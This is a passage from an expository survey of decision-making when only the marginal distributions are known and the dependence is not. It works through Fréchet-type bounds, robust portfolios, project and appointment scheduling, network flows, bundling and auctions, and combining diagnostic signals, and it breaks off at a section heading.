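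The error depends on the interaction in the table, which Loginov measures by

ρ(g) = the largest value of |g(x, y) + g(x′, y′) − g(x, y′) − g(x′, y)| over all x < x′ and y < y′.

Let ε be the largest difference |C(u, v) − uv| between the copula C and independence. The worst error is at least ρ(g) × ε. Loginov also proves that it is at most ρ(g) times half the total variation between the copula and independence. If the copula is Gaussian, which is the dependence of jointly normal variables, and its correlation λ is small, the worst error is approximately ρ(g)|λ|/(2π).

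For the factory product that needs both parts, ρ(g) is 100. If the copula is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.2, assuming independence misstates expected earnings by at most 3.2, whatever the suppliers' separate probabilities are. With an unrestricted copula, the error can reach 25.

Loginov tests the bounds on 909 patients with colon cancer. Doctors look up a tumour's stage in a table using two grades, one for its depth and one for the number of affected lymph nodes. Registries often publish the two grades separately, so analysts may combine them as if they were independent. Assuming independence puts 17.4 per cent of these patients in the most advanced substage, IIIC, while the actual share is 18.5 per cent. The two marginals alone allow any share from 4.5 to 20.2 per cent.

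The fitted Gaussian copula has a correlation of about 0.15, which limits the error for this substage to 2.4 percentage points under any marginals. Two other copula families that also fit the data give limits of about 3 points. All three limits are far tighter than the Fréchet range, but they rely on estimated dependence. The 95 per cent interval for the Gaussian limit runs from 0.8 to 4.0 points, and we cannot conclude from one group of patients that the same copula applies elsewhere.

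### Diversification when dependence is unknown

Investors usually diversify because gains on one asset may offset losses on another. That benefit is not guaranteed when the dependence between assets is unknown. Liu and Liu (2026) show in *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty* that the robust portfolio often consists of a single asset.

Let w₁, …, wₙ be nonnegative portfolio weights that add up to 1, and let ESᵢ be the expected shortfall of asset i. As with any sum of losses, the portfolio's worst-case expected shortfall is the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts, w₁ES₁ + … + wₙESₙ. This is linear in the weights, so putting everything into the asset with the lowest expected shortfall is optimal, however small its advantage. If two assets have expected shortfalls of 10 and 10.1, the robust investor holds only the first, even though holding both would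 be much safer under most dependences.

When the assets' expected shortfalls are equal, all portfolios tie in the worst case, so the worst case gives the investor no reason to choose or avoid diversification. An even split is then no riskier than a single asset, whatever the dependence, and it is often safer.

With value-at-risk, spreading money across assets can make the worst case worse. Each of the eight Pareto losses in the section on sums has a 99 per cent value-at-risk of 9. Dividing the investment equally among them gives a value-at-risk between 9/8 = 1.1 and 141.7/8 = 17.7, depending on the copula. Liu and Liu prove that holding a single asset is optimal if the loss densities all decrease or all increase in the tail, or if there are only two assets. In these cases the convolution bound is exact. For each division of the tail probability, the bound is linear in the weights, so the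 lowest value over all divisions is a concave function of the weights and has a minimum at a corner of the set of portfolios, where the investor holds one asset.

For standard deviation, whether diversification helps depends on the shapes of the marginals. Normal losses are perfectly correlated when they are comonotonic, so the worst-case standard deviation is again a weighted average and one asset is enough. Now suppose both losses have mean 0 and variance 1, but one is normal and the other has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Their highest possible correlation is about 0.98, so an even split lowers the worst-case standard deviation from 1 to about 0.995.

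Liu and Liu also compare robust portfolios with portfolios optimal under independence. Their three assets have expected losses of 4, 4.8 and 5.3 and standard deviations of 2.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The first two losses are normal and the third has a shifted lognormal distribution. The investor minimises the expected loss plus κ times the standard deviation.

| κ | Weights under independence | Weights under the worst dependence |
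|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 0.75 | 22%, 71%, 7% | 0%, 20%, 80% |
| 1.00 | 6%, 21%, 73% | 0%, 1%, 99% |
| 1.25 | 4%, 16%, 80% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

A proposed compromise is to minimise ω times the worst-case risk plus 1 − ω times the risk under a reference model. Even a small weight on the reference model can restore diversification. Suppose two normal losses have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, and are independent under the reference model. An investor who measures risk by standard deviation then holds both assets when ω is below 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

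## Linear and discrete optimisation with random coefficients

Some payoffs are themselves the result of an optimisation. A project takes as long as its longest chain of tasks, and a shopper gets the utility of the best product on the shelf. We can write such a payoff as

Z(c) = max { c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ : x in S },

where S is a finite set of possible solutions and c₁, …, cₙ are random coefficients with known marginals and unknown dependence. In the project, cᵢ is the duration of task i. Each x in S describes a chain of tasks, with xᵢ = 1 if task i belongs to the chain and xᵢ = 0 if not. When Z is a duration or a cost, the worst case is its highest expected value.

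### The largest of several quantities

In the simplest case, each solution selects a single coefficient, so Z is the largest of c₁, …, cₙ. Write (a)₊ for max{0, a}. For any number t,

max{c₁, …, cₙ} ≤ t + (c₁ − t)₊ + … + (cₙ − t)₊,

because the right-hand side is at least t and at least as large as every cᵢ. It is also additive, so its expectation is the same under every dependence. Choosing the best t gives

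E[max{c₁, …, cₙ}] ≤ min over t of { t + E(c₁ − t)₊ + … + E(cₙ − t)₊ }.

If the marginals are continuous, raising t by a small h adds h to the first term and subtracts about h × [P(c₁ > t) + … + P(cₙ > t)] from the others. The minimum is therefore at a value t\* where these probabilities add up to 1. We can then couple the coefficients so that exactly one of them exceeds t\* in every outcome. Both sides of the first inequality then equal that coefficient, so the bound is exact.

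For n variables that are uniform on [0,1], t\* = 1 − 1/n and each E(cᵢ − t\*)₊ is 1/(2n²). The highest expected maximum is therefore 1 − 1/n + 1/(2n) = 1 − 1/(2n), compared with n/(n + 1) under independence.

| Number of uniform variables | Comonotonic | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

With many variables, assuming independence hardly changes the expected maximum, while assuming comonotonicity almost halves it.

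The same coupling also maximises the probability that the largest coefficient exceeds s, for every s. If s is at least t\*, the events cᵢ > s are mutually exclusive, so this probability is the sum of their probabilities, which is the Fréchet upper bound. If s is below t\*, the probability is 1. Lin, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Optimal transport and risk measurement for order statistics*, call this dependence tail counter-monotonic. They show that it maximises the value-at-risk and expected shortfall of the largest coefficient, and the expectation of every increasing function of it. For a sum, by contrast, the worst copula changes with the threshold.

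For the second-largest value and other intermediate ranks, the worst coupling can change with the threshold. These ranks matter when several sites share a reserve, because the k-th largest disruption exceeds a level exactly when the disruptions at k or more sites exceed it. Lin and colleagues apply their bounds to flight disruptions at eight US airports and find that assuming either independence or comonotonicity can leave the reserve too small.

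### The longest path in a project

Meilijson and Nadas (1979), in *Convex majorization with an application to the length of critical paths*, extended this bound to projects in which some tasks must wait for others. Choose a planned duration tᵢ for each task. If every task took exactly its planned time, the project would take Z(t). A task that overruns can delay the project by no more than its own overrun, so

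Z(c) ≤ Z(t) + (c₁ − t₁)₊ + … + (cₙ − tₙ)₊.

The highest expected completion time is the minimum over t of the expectation of the right-hand side. This is a convex problem, so standard methods can solve it.

Suppose builders lay an extension's foundations and then put up its walls, while a workshop makes the windows. The foundations and walls each take 2 to 4 weeks and the windows take 4 to 8, all uniformly distributed. The building work and the windows each take 6 weeks on average. With planned durations of 3, 3 and 6 weeks, Z(t) is 6 and the expected overruns are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 weeks, so the expected completion time is at most 7 weeks.

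A coupling that attains 7 weeks puts the foundations and walls in the upper half of their ranges exactly when the windows are in the lower half of theirs. The longer chain then takes 7 weeks on average, whichever half the windows are in. Under independence the expected completion time is about 6.6 weeks, and under comonotonicity it is 6, because both chains then always take the same time.

Meilijson and Nadas also calculate the probability that each chain is the bottleneck, which is ½ for both here. The same method bounds the expected delay beyond a deadline. For a deadline of 7 weeks, we choose planned durations that make the longest chain take 7 weeks, such as 3.5, 3.5 and 7. The expected overruns then add up to 0.25 weeks, so the expected delay is at most 0.25 weeks, however the durations depend on each other.

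### The marginal distribution model

In 1986 Gideon Weiss found similar bounds for shortest paths, maximum flows and network reliability. Natarajan, Song and Teo (2009), in *Persistency Model and Its Applications in Choice Modeling*, treated discrete optimisation in general. Their marginal distribution model assumes that the coefficients have the joint distribution that maximises E[Z(c)] for the given marginals. They solved it assuming that the marginals are continuous and the optimal solution is almost surely unique. Chen and colleagues later removed both assumptions.

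Their main theorem replaces the search for a joint distribution of n coefficients with two easier steps. Let Q be a probability distribution over the solutions in S, and let Qᵢ be the marginal distribution of xᵢ under Q. Then

max over P in Γ(F₁, …, Fₙ) of E_P[Z(c)] = max over Q of { M₁(Q₁) + … + Mₙ(Qₙ) },

where Mᵢ(Qᵢ) is the highest expectation of cᵢxᵢ over all couplings of Fᵢ and Qᵢ. Each Mᵢ is a transport problem with only two marginals. The product cᵢxᵢ is supermodular, so the comonotonic coupling solves it.

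To prove that the left-hand side is no larger, take any joint distribution P and choose an optimal solution x for each outcome c. These solutions have some distribution Q, and each pair (cᵢ, xᵢ) is a coupling of Fᵢ and Qᵢ. The expected value of Z is the sum of the expectations of cᵢxᵢ, so it is at most M₁(Q₁) + … + Mₙ(Qₙ).

For the other direction, we take any Q, draw a solution x from it, and then draw each cᵢ separately from its conditional distribution given xᵢ under the comonotonic coupling. Every coefficient has the right marginal, and the expected objective value of x is M₁(Q₁) + … + Mₙ(Qₙ). The best solution for the drawn coefficients has an objective value at least as high as that of x.

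If xᵢ is 0 or 1 and equals 1 with probability qᵢ, the comonotonic coupling sets xᵢ = 1 exactly when cᵢ is in the top share qᵢ of its distribution. So

Mᵢ(Qᵢ) = ∫ Fᵢ⁻¹(u) du, taken from 1 − qᵢ to 1.

In the building project, let q be the probability that the drawn solution is the chain of foundations and walls. The three integrals sum to 6 + 4q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum, again 7 weeks, at q = ½.

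### Choice probabilities

When Q is optimal, the two sides of the theorem are equal, so the drawn solution x is optimal for the drawn coefficients with probability 1. Q is therefore the distribution of the optimal solution under the worst-case dependence. If the solutions consist of zeros and ones, qᵢ is the probability that the optimal solution includes item i, which Natarajan and colleagues call its persistence value.

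Chen and colleagues prove that these probabilities are unique if the marginals are continuous, even when several distributions Q are optimal. For 0–1 solutions, this is because continuity makes each integral above strictly concave in qᵢ, so an equal mixture of two optimal distributions with different values of qᵢ would do better than either. Uniqueness can fail without continuity. If a coefficient is always zero, for example, including the item makes no difference, so any probability is optimal.

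Economists can use this result to model what consumers buy. Let cᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ be the utility of product i, where vᵢ is a constant and eᵢ varies between consumers. Each consumer picks the product with the highest utility. By the argument for the largest of several quantities, product i has the market share

qᵢ = P(vᵢ + eᵢ > t), with t chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

If every eᵢ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, then qᵢ = e^(vᵢ − t), and choosing t so that the shares sum to 1 gives qᵢ = e^(vᵢ)/(e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ)). This is the multinomial logit model, the standard formula for market shares. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) notes that the marginal distribution model is equivalent to one in which a single representative agent chooses all the shares. In the notation used here, the agent maximises the sum of the integrals Mᵢ, which rewards spreading purchases over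 several products.

This model assumes the dependence that gives consumers the highest expected utility. Real tastes may not follow it, so the model must be justified by its predictions and by how easy it is to compute. On survey data about transport choices, Natarajan and colleagues obtained estimates at least as good as those of logit and of cross-nested logit, a more flexible variant.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Nonparametric Approach with Marginals for Modeling Consumer Choice*, ask which sales data the model can explain if we may choose any marginals. Each range of products has its own threshold t, and a higher threshold lowers the share of every product. The data therefore fit the model only if we can rank the ranges consistently by their thresholds. We can check this with a linear program of polynomial size. The same check is computationally intractable for the random utility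 model, which allows any joint distribution of utilities but uses the same one for every range.

The single threshold also limits the model. Suppose a café sells black tea, filter coffee and green tea, and then replaces the green tea with espresso. We would expect black tea to gain customers and filter coffee to lose them. The marginal distribution model cannot produce this result, because the first change requires a lower threshold and the second a higher one. A random utility model can produce it if tastes for similar drinks are positively correlated. Ruan and colleagues show that each model can explain some data that the other cannot.

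In experiments with real data, the marginal distribution model was on average 27.2 per cent better than multinomial logit at ranking product ranges by revenue. The range it predicted to be best earned 9.2 per cent more on average than the one logit selected.

### Which problems are hard

For any fixed coefficients, linear programming finds Z(c) quickly when S consists of the corners of a polytope, a region that linear inequalities define. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the highest expected value of Z is nevertheless NP-hard for such sets. In their proof, each coefficient is either 1 or −1. When all the dual functions are zero, the separation problem is to find the largest Z(c) over all 2ⁿ combinations of signs. For a given x, the best signs make every term cᵢxᵢ nonnegative, so the problem becomes

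maximise |x₁| + … + |xₙ| over x in S.

Maximising this norm over a polytope is NP-hard. The separation problem is equivalent to computing the worst case, so computing the worst case is NP-hard too.

The difficulty disappears if all the solutions consist of zeros and ones and we know a short list of inequalities that describes their convex hull, as we do for the chains of tasks in a project. Q then matters only through the vector of probabilities (q₁, …, qₙ), and the possible vectors are exactly the points of the convex hull. We can therefore find the worst case by maximising a concave function, the sum of the integrals above, over this polytope.

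When xᵢ can take more than two values, its mean no longer determines the largest possible expectation of cᵢxᵢ. Let cᵢ be uniform on [0,1] and let xᵢ have mean 1. If xᵢ is always 1, the expectation is ½. If xᵢ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the comonotonic coupling raises the expectation to ¾. We therefore need the whole distribution of each xᵢ, and the set of distributions that the xᵢ can have together may have no short description.

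Chen and colleagues identify some sets for which a short description exists. One type, the L-natural convex sets, contains all integer vectors that satisfy given bounds on each xᵢ and on each difference xᵢ − xⱼ. For instance, if xᵢ − xⱼ can be at most d, then xᵢ ≥ s and xⱼ ≤ s − d − 1 cannot both hold. The marginals of Q must therefore satisfy

P(xᵢ ≥ s) + P(xⱼ ≤ s − d − 1) ≤ 1 for every s.

These inequalities are also sufficient, because when they hold, the comonotonic coupling of x₁, …, xₙ keeps every difference within its limit. The number of inequalities is polynomial in the number of variables and the number of values each can take.

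Suppose a firm must divide resources that shorten n jobs before it knows how long the jobs will take or in which order a single machine will process them. The first job delays all n completion times, the second delays n − 1, and so on. The worst order therefore starts with the longest job. There are n! orders, but the marginals of Q involve only the n² probabilities that job i has rank j. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, these probabilities can form any nonnegative n × n table whose rows and columns each sum to 1.

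The total completion time is submodular in the durations, since lengthening a job adds the most time when it is already the longest. The price of correlations is therefore at most about 1.58. It was close to 1 in 100 random problems that Chen and colleagues generated, each with five jobs and five possible durations per job. Assuming independence doesn't make the planning easier, because an exact solution then has to include all 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of durations, while the size of the robust linear program grows only with the number of jobs times the number of durations.

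### Appointment scheduling

The clinic from the section on optimal transport assigns patient i a slot of length sᵢ, and the consultation takes a random time cᵢ. The first patient doesn't wait, and each later waiting time follows from the one before:

wᵢ₊₁ = max{0, wᵢ + cᵢ − sᵢ}.

The last value, wₙ₊₁, is the doctor's overtime. The slots cannot add up to more than the session length, and the clinic minimises the worst-case expected total of waiting times and overtime. For fixed slots, this total is the optimal value of a linear program with coefficients cᵢ − sᵢ.

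Suppose two consultations in a 40-minute session each last 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability. If each has a 20-minute slot, the total depends on both durations as follows.

| First consultation | Second consultation | Second patient's wait | Overtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The expected total is 12.5 minutes under independence. It is 15 if both consultations are always equally long and 10 if one is always short when the other is long.

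Chen and colleagues prove that the total is supermodular in the consultation times for any number of patients and any slots. An extra minute with one patient delays later patients only until the doctor catches up, which takes longer when other consultations are also long. The comonotonic copula is therefore worst for every schedule, so the clinic can choose the slots under that copula alone. In the example, the best robust schedule has a first slot of 30 minutes and a second of 10. The second patient then never waits, and the expected overtime is 10 minutes under every dependence. The doctor is idle for 20 minutes whenever the first consultation is short, but the objective does not include idle time.

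Chen and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the full marginals instead of only their means and variances. For each of three types of distribution, they generated 100 problems with five patients each. The mean durations were between 30 and 60, the standard deviations were at most 30 per cent of the means, and the session was slightly longer than the total mean duration. For each problem they computed two robust schedules, one from the full marginals and one from the means and variances, and simulated both with independent durations.

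| Distribution of durations | Average reduction in expected waiting from using full marginals |
|---|---|
| Normal | 24.6% |
| Lognormal | 24.2% |
| Gamma | 20.0% |

So knowing the shape of the marginals makes the robust schedule considerably less cautious. The table doesn't show how much longer patients wait than under the best schedule for independent durations, and a clinic would need that comparison to judge how much it would lose by choosing a robust schedule.

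*Distributionally robust optimization with marginals* (Chen, 2019) uses actual sales data to study a related problem, how many units a HEMA supermarket in China should stock when demand arrives through several channels and in successive half-hour periods. For products with low to medium sales, the robust stock levels generally did better than those from a standard inventory rule.

### Maximum flow

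The maximum flow problem is to find the most that can pass from a source to a sink through a network of links with limited capacities. If the capacities c₁, …, cₙ are random, the worst case is the lowest expected flow. The maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut that separates the source from the sink. A cut either includes a link or doesn't, so this is another problem with 0–1 solutions, except that Z is now a minimum.

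Let Z(w) be the maximum flow when the capacities are fixed at w₁, …, wₙ. Each unit of capacity that is missing from a link reduces the flow by at most one unit, so

Z(c) ≥ Z(w) − (w₁ − c₁)₊ − … − (wₙ − cₙ)₊.

With the best choice of w, the expectation of the right-hand side equals the lowest expected flow. When each capacity takes finitely many values, Chen and colleagues compute this flow by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms have long existed. They replace each link with several parallel links, one for each step between successive capacity values. Each unit of flow on one of these links has a cost equal to the probability that the original link's capacity is below the upper end of that step. Each unit that reaches the sink lowers the total cost by 1.

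Suppose a pipeline consists of sections in series, and each section can carry 100 units with probability 0.7 but only 40 otherwise. We can model each section as two parallel links, one with capacity 40 and no penalty, and one with capacity 60 and a penalty of 0.3 per unit. Each unit delivered adds 1 to the objective. With two sections, a unit sent through both penalised links adds a net 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the lowest expected flow is 40 + 60 × 0.4 = 64. With four sections, the total penalty of 1.2 per unit would exceed the 1 gained, so the model sends only the first 40 units and the lowest expected flow is 40.

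| Sections in series | Comonotonic | Independent | Lowest expected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 69.4 | 64 |
| 4 | 82 | 54.4 | 40 |

Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Max Flow*, point out that in a general network the expected flow under independence is #P-hard to compute, which makes it at least as hard as many counting problems with no known fast algorithm. The worst case is easy by comparison, and they also show how to find the dependence that causes it:

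1. Solve the dual of the minimum-cost flow problem. This assigns each node a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the source and 0 for the sink.
2. Draw a threshold uniformly from [0,1]. The links that lead from a node above the threshold to a node at or below it form a cut. A link from a node with number a to one with a lower number b is in this cut with probability a − b.
3. For each link in the cut, draw its capacity from the lowest share a − b of its distribution. Draw the capacities of all other links from the remaining parts of their distributions.

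In the two-section pipeline, the middle node can have the number 0.5. Each section then forms the cut half of the time, and its capacity is 40 in 60 per cent of those cases. The section outside the cut always has capacity 100, so the two sections never fail together. As the threshold rises, the set of nodes above it can only shrink, so a network with m nodes needs at most m − 1 different cuts.

The formula still works if we can pay to add capacity before the random capacities are known. Adding sᵢ units to link i replaces cᵢ with cᵢ + sᵢ, and the problem of reaching a target expected flow at the lowest cost remains convex. In the pipeline with four sections, adding 60 units of capacity to one section raises the lowest expected flow only from 40 to 46, but adding 60 units to a second section raises it to 64. If no two sections fail at the same time, the three unreliable sections left after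 the first addition restrict the flow 90 per cent of the time, and the two left after the second restrict it 60 per cent of the time.

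## Selling several goods and combining several sources of information

A shop may know how much its customers would pay for a coffee machine and for a grinder, but not whether the same customers value both. A doctor may know how reliable two symptoms are as signs of a disease, but not how often they occur together. To do as well as possible under the worst-case dependence, the shop should price each good separately, and the doctor should sometimes ignore one of the symptoms.

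### Separate prices or a bundle

Suppose the grinder and the machine are each worth 1 or 2 to the buyer, with equal probability, and cost the shop nothing. The pair is worth the sum of the two values. Each good earns 1 on average whether its price is 1 or 2, so selling the goods separately earns 2 in total. The shop could instead sell only the pair, for 3.

| Buyer's two values | Chance of selling the pair at 3 | Revenue from the bundle | Revenue from separate prices |
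|---|---|---|---|
| Always different | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Independent | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Always equal | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the values are always equal, no other offer earns more than 2 either. The shop can offer any menu, including lotteries over the goods. Suppose a buyer with low values chooses an option that delivers q goods on average for a payment t, and a buyer with high values chooses Q goods for T. The low-value buyer won't pay more than the goods are worth, so t ≤ q. The high-value buyer must not prefer the other option, so 2Q − T ≥ 2q − t. Expected revenue is therefore

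½t + ½T ≤ ½t + ½(2Q − 2q + t) = Q − q + t ≤ Q ≤ 2.

No menu guarantees more revenue than separate prices do. Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, proves this for any number of goods and any marginals, provided the buyer values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods. The highest guaranteed revenue is the sum of what each good would earn if sold optimally on its own. The theorem also covers goods that come in several qualities or quantities; the seller then offers a separate menu for each good.

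Separate prices earn the same revenue under every dependence, which makes them a natural candidate. But as Carroll notes, this doesn't prove that they are best, because some bundle's revenue could vary with the dependence and still always be higher. The proof needs a joint distribution under which no menu earns more than separate prices.

### Why the comonotonic distribution is not always worst

Comonotonic values work in the example above because the two goods have the same marginal. They fail in another example from Carroll, where the grinder is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability and the machine is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Separate prices earn 1 + 2 = 3. If the values are comonotonic, the possible pairs are (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4). The shop can offer the grinder for 1, the machine for 3 and both for 5. With ties broken in the shop's favour, the three types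 of buyer choose the grinder, the machine and the pair respectively, and revenue is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/2 × 5 = 10/3.

Carroll's method gives a different joint distribution, which limits revenue to 3:

| | Machine worth 2 | Machine worth 3 | Machine worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinder worth 1 | 15/60 | 6/60 | 9/60 |
| Grinder worth 2 | 5/60 | 4/60 | 21/60 |

The same menu now earns only 2.9. Some buyers who value the machine at 4 value the grinder at only 1, so they buy the machine alone for 3.

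Carroll uses virtual values to show that no menu earns more than 3. A buyer's virtual value for a good is the buyer's value minus what the seller must concede to other buyers to keep them from choosing the option meant for this one. Considered separately, the grinder has virtual values of 0 and 2, and the machine has virtual values of 0, 0 and 4. Carroll chooses the joint distribution so that the virtual value of the two goods together is the sum of their separate virtual values. Expected revenue cannot exceed the expected virtual value of what the seller delivers, which is at most ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3.

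The comonotonic distribution does work if the marginals have continuous, positive densities and each good's virtual value is negative below some level and positive above it.

### How much a seller must know before bundling

A seller who knows that the values are independent should usually bundle. Suppose the values are continuous, and shares s₁ and s₂ of buyers purchase the two goods at the best separate prices. A small discount ε on the pair costs the seller εs₁s₂ in revenue from buyers who would have bought both anyway, but it also leads some buyers of one good to add the other. At the best separate price for a good, a small price cut gains as much revenue from new buyers as it loses on existing sales. The extra sales of each good are therefore worth about εs₁s₂, and the seller's net gain is about 2εs₁s₂ − εs₁s₂ = εs₁s₂. Carroll credits this argument to McAfee, McMillan and Whinston (1989).

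Economists have also long recommended bundling when buyers who value one good highly tend to value the other less. Carroll tested this on 1,000 random pairs of marginals, with values from 1 to 5, by restricting the ambiguity set to joint distributions without positive correlation. Separate prices still gave the highest guarantee in 975 cases. But if the values are continuous and the correlation is also non-positive within every rectangle of values, a small discount on the pair, with its size drawn at random from two options, guarantees more than separate prices.

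Carroll defends the seemingly odd assumption that a seller knows every marginal perfectly and nothing about the dependence. He argues that any assumption in between would also be questionable, and that a shopkeeper with a thousand products might well estimate demand for each one but give up on the joint distribution. He regards the theorem mainly as a benchmark. It shows that the case for bundling must rest on some knowledge of how the values are related.

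### Extensions, and where separation fails

In *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*, Gravin and Lu discuss Carroll's framework and their extension of it to a buyer with a limited budget. In the extension, the seller decides in advance how much of the budget can go towards each good, and again sells the goods separately.

Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, look for a common reason that such simple policies are optimal. They call a policy knowledge-based if it depends only on information for which the designer has a probability distribution. In their main model, such a policy is optimal if, for each value of that information, a single worst-case type can represent the incentives of everyone who shares that value. The designer then gains nothing in the worst case by asking people about anything else. An extension of the model includes Carroll's theorem as a special case.

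They also show that separation can fail against unknown correlation when the parties cannot exchange money. Suppose a manager always wants funding for a project, which is worth 1 or 3 to the manager with equal probability. Funding it loses the company 1 when it is worth 1 to the manager and gains the company 1 when it is worth 3. The manager would also like new offices, which are worth 2 to the manager and cost the company nothing. If the company decides on the project separately, the manager always asks for it, and the company gains nothing on average. If the manager must choose between the two, giving up the offices acts as a price for the project, so the manager picks the project only when it is worth 3, and the company gains ½ on average. This gain is guaranteed because the value of the offices is certain, which leaves only one possible joint distribution.

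The company loses this guarantee if it doesn't know how much the manager values the offices. A manager who doesn't care about them always picks the project, and one who values them at 5 never does. Zhang and Zhou prove that when the uncertainty is about how someone trades off different decisions, as it is here, making those decisions separately can be optimal even without payments.

Other kinds of uncertainty can favour bundling. Deb and Roesler show in *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2021) that a seller who doesn't know what buyers will learn about the goods before buying should sell only the full bundle, at a random price. The buyer's decision then depends only on the estimated value of the bundle, so the buyer's information can hurt the seller in fewer ways. *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors* (2022) considers a seller who doesn't know the marginals either and wants to minimise regret,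 the gap between actual revenue and the most a fully informed seller could have earned. Separate random prices and a randomly priced bundle are then both optimal.

### Auctions

The unknown dependence may also be between different bidders' values for a single good. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding their true value, so expected revenue is the expected second-highest value.

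Suppose n bidders have values that are uniform on [0,1]. The values add up to at most the highest value plus n − 1 times the second-highest. Their sum has expectation n/2, and the expected highest value is at most 1 − 1/(2n), as the previous section showed. The expected second-highest value is therefore at least

(n/2 − 1 + 1/(2n))/(n − 1) = (n − 1)/(2n).

Under the worst dependence, exactly one bidder is in the top 1/n of the range and all the others have the same lower value. The guarantee is 0.25 with two bidders and 0.45 with ten, compared with 0.33 and 0.82 under independence. No auction can guarantee more than 0.5, because if all the bidders always have the same value, the good is worth only 0.5 to the winner on average. With many bidders, the second-price auction is therefore close to the best possible. Wei He and Jiangtao Li proved a general version of this result in a 2022 paper.

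With few bidders, a reserve price can help. The table shows the expected revenue from two bidders with uniform values.

| Reserve price | Independent | Worst dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.395 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.313 |

The reserve with the highest guarantee is 1/3, lower than the 1/2 that is best when values are independent. Under the worst dependence for a reserve of 1/3, either both bidders' values are above the reserve or neither is, and when both are, they sum to 4/3. The good therefore sells with probability 2/3, at an average price of 1/2 when it sells. He and Li also show that a random reserve gives the highest guarantee among auctions in which only the highest bidder can win and truthful bidding is always optimal.

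The best auction is usually complicated when the bidders have different marginals. Bei, Gravin, Lu and Tang showed in 2019 that a seller can approach the bidders one at a time, with a fixed price for each, and still guarantee at least about a fifth of what the best auction guarantees. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, assume nearly the opposite, that the bidders are independent but the seller knows only the distribution of, for example, the second-highest value. A second-price auction with a suitable reserve then achieves about 59 per cent of the best possible guarantee.

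### When one source of information is enough

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study a decision-maker who knows how often each source gives each signal in each state of the world, but not how the signals are correlated given the state. There is thus one Fréchet ambiguity set for each state.

In their example, a patient has Covid or flu with equal probability. Treatment has a payoff of 30 if the patient has Covid and −20 if the patient has flu. Coughs occur in 90 per cent of Covid cases and 50 per cent of flu cases, while fevers occur in 50 per cent of Covid cases and 90 per cent of flu cases. Treating only patients who cough gives an expected payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5, however coughs and fevers are correlated. Treating only patients without a fever gives 6.5.

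No rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5. To see this, suppose the symptoms occur together as follows.

| | Cough and fever | Cough only | Fever only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given Covid | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability given flu | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution to expected payoff if treated | 2 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 0 |

Even a doctor who knew these probabilities would treat exactly the patients who cough, for a payoff of 2 + 6.5 = 8.5. A doctor who assumed that the symptoms were independent given the disease would also treat patients with neither symptom and would expect a payoff of 8.75. The worst correlation for that rule reduces its payoff to 7.5.

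de Oliveira and colleagues prove that relying on the best single source is always optimal when there are two states and two actions. Any rule amounts to a pair of numbers, the probability of treatment given Covid and the probability of treatment given flu. Each source makes some set of pairs possible. With two states, there is a joint distribution under which all the sources together allow only these pairs and mixtures of them. The expected payoff is linear in the pair, so no mixture does better than the best pair from a single source.

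### More actions and more states

With more than two actions, using several sources can be better than using one. Suppose a second drug gains 30 for flu patients and loses 20 for Covid patients, and a patient can take either drug, both or neither. Using only coughs or only fevers for both decisions guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. Using coughs to decide on the Covid drug and fevers to decide on the flu drug guarantees 17. A headache that indicates the right disease 72 per cent of the time would guarantee 8 for each drug, and its total of 16 would make it the best single symptom. But the doctor could ignore it, because coughs are better for deciding on the Covid drug and fevers are better for deciding on the flu drug.

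The same approach works for any decision with two states. We rank the actions, treat each step to the next action as a separate yes-or-no decision, and use the best source for each step. Suppose a drug comes in a moderate dose that gains 30 or loses 20, and a high dose that gains 50 or loses 50. The robust rule uses coughs for the step from no drug to the moderate dose and fevers for the step from moderate to high. Patients with only a cough get the high dose, patients with only a fever get nothing, and everyone else gets the moderate dose. This guarantees 12, while either symptom alone gives 10. With k actions, we never need more than k − 1 sources.

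With three states, even a yes-or-no decision may need two sources. In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, acting contributes 1 to the expected payoff in each of states A and C, and −0.9 in state B. One test reveals only whether the state is A, and the other only whether it is C. With either test alone, the best policy is to act regardless of the result, which yields 1.1. Together the tests identify the state, and the payoff is 2. Not knowing the correlation between the tests does not lower this payoff, because the state determines both results. In general, the best rule still divides the decision into parts and assigns each part to its best source, but the worst joint distribution now depends on the decision, whereas with two states the same joint distribution is worst for every decision.

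### Deciding before or after seeing the signals

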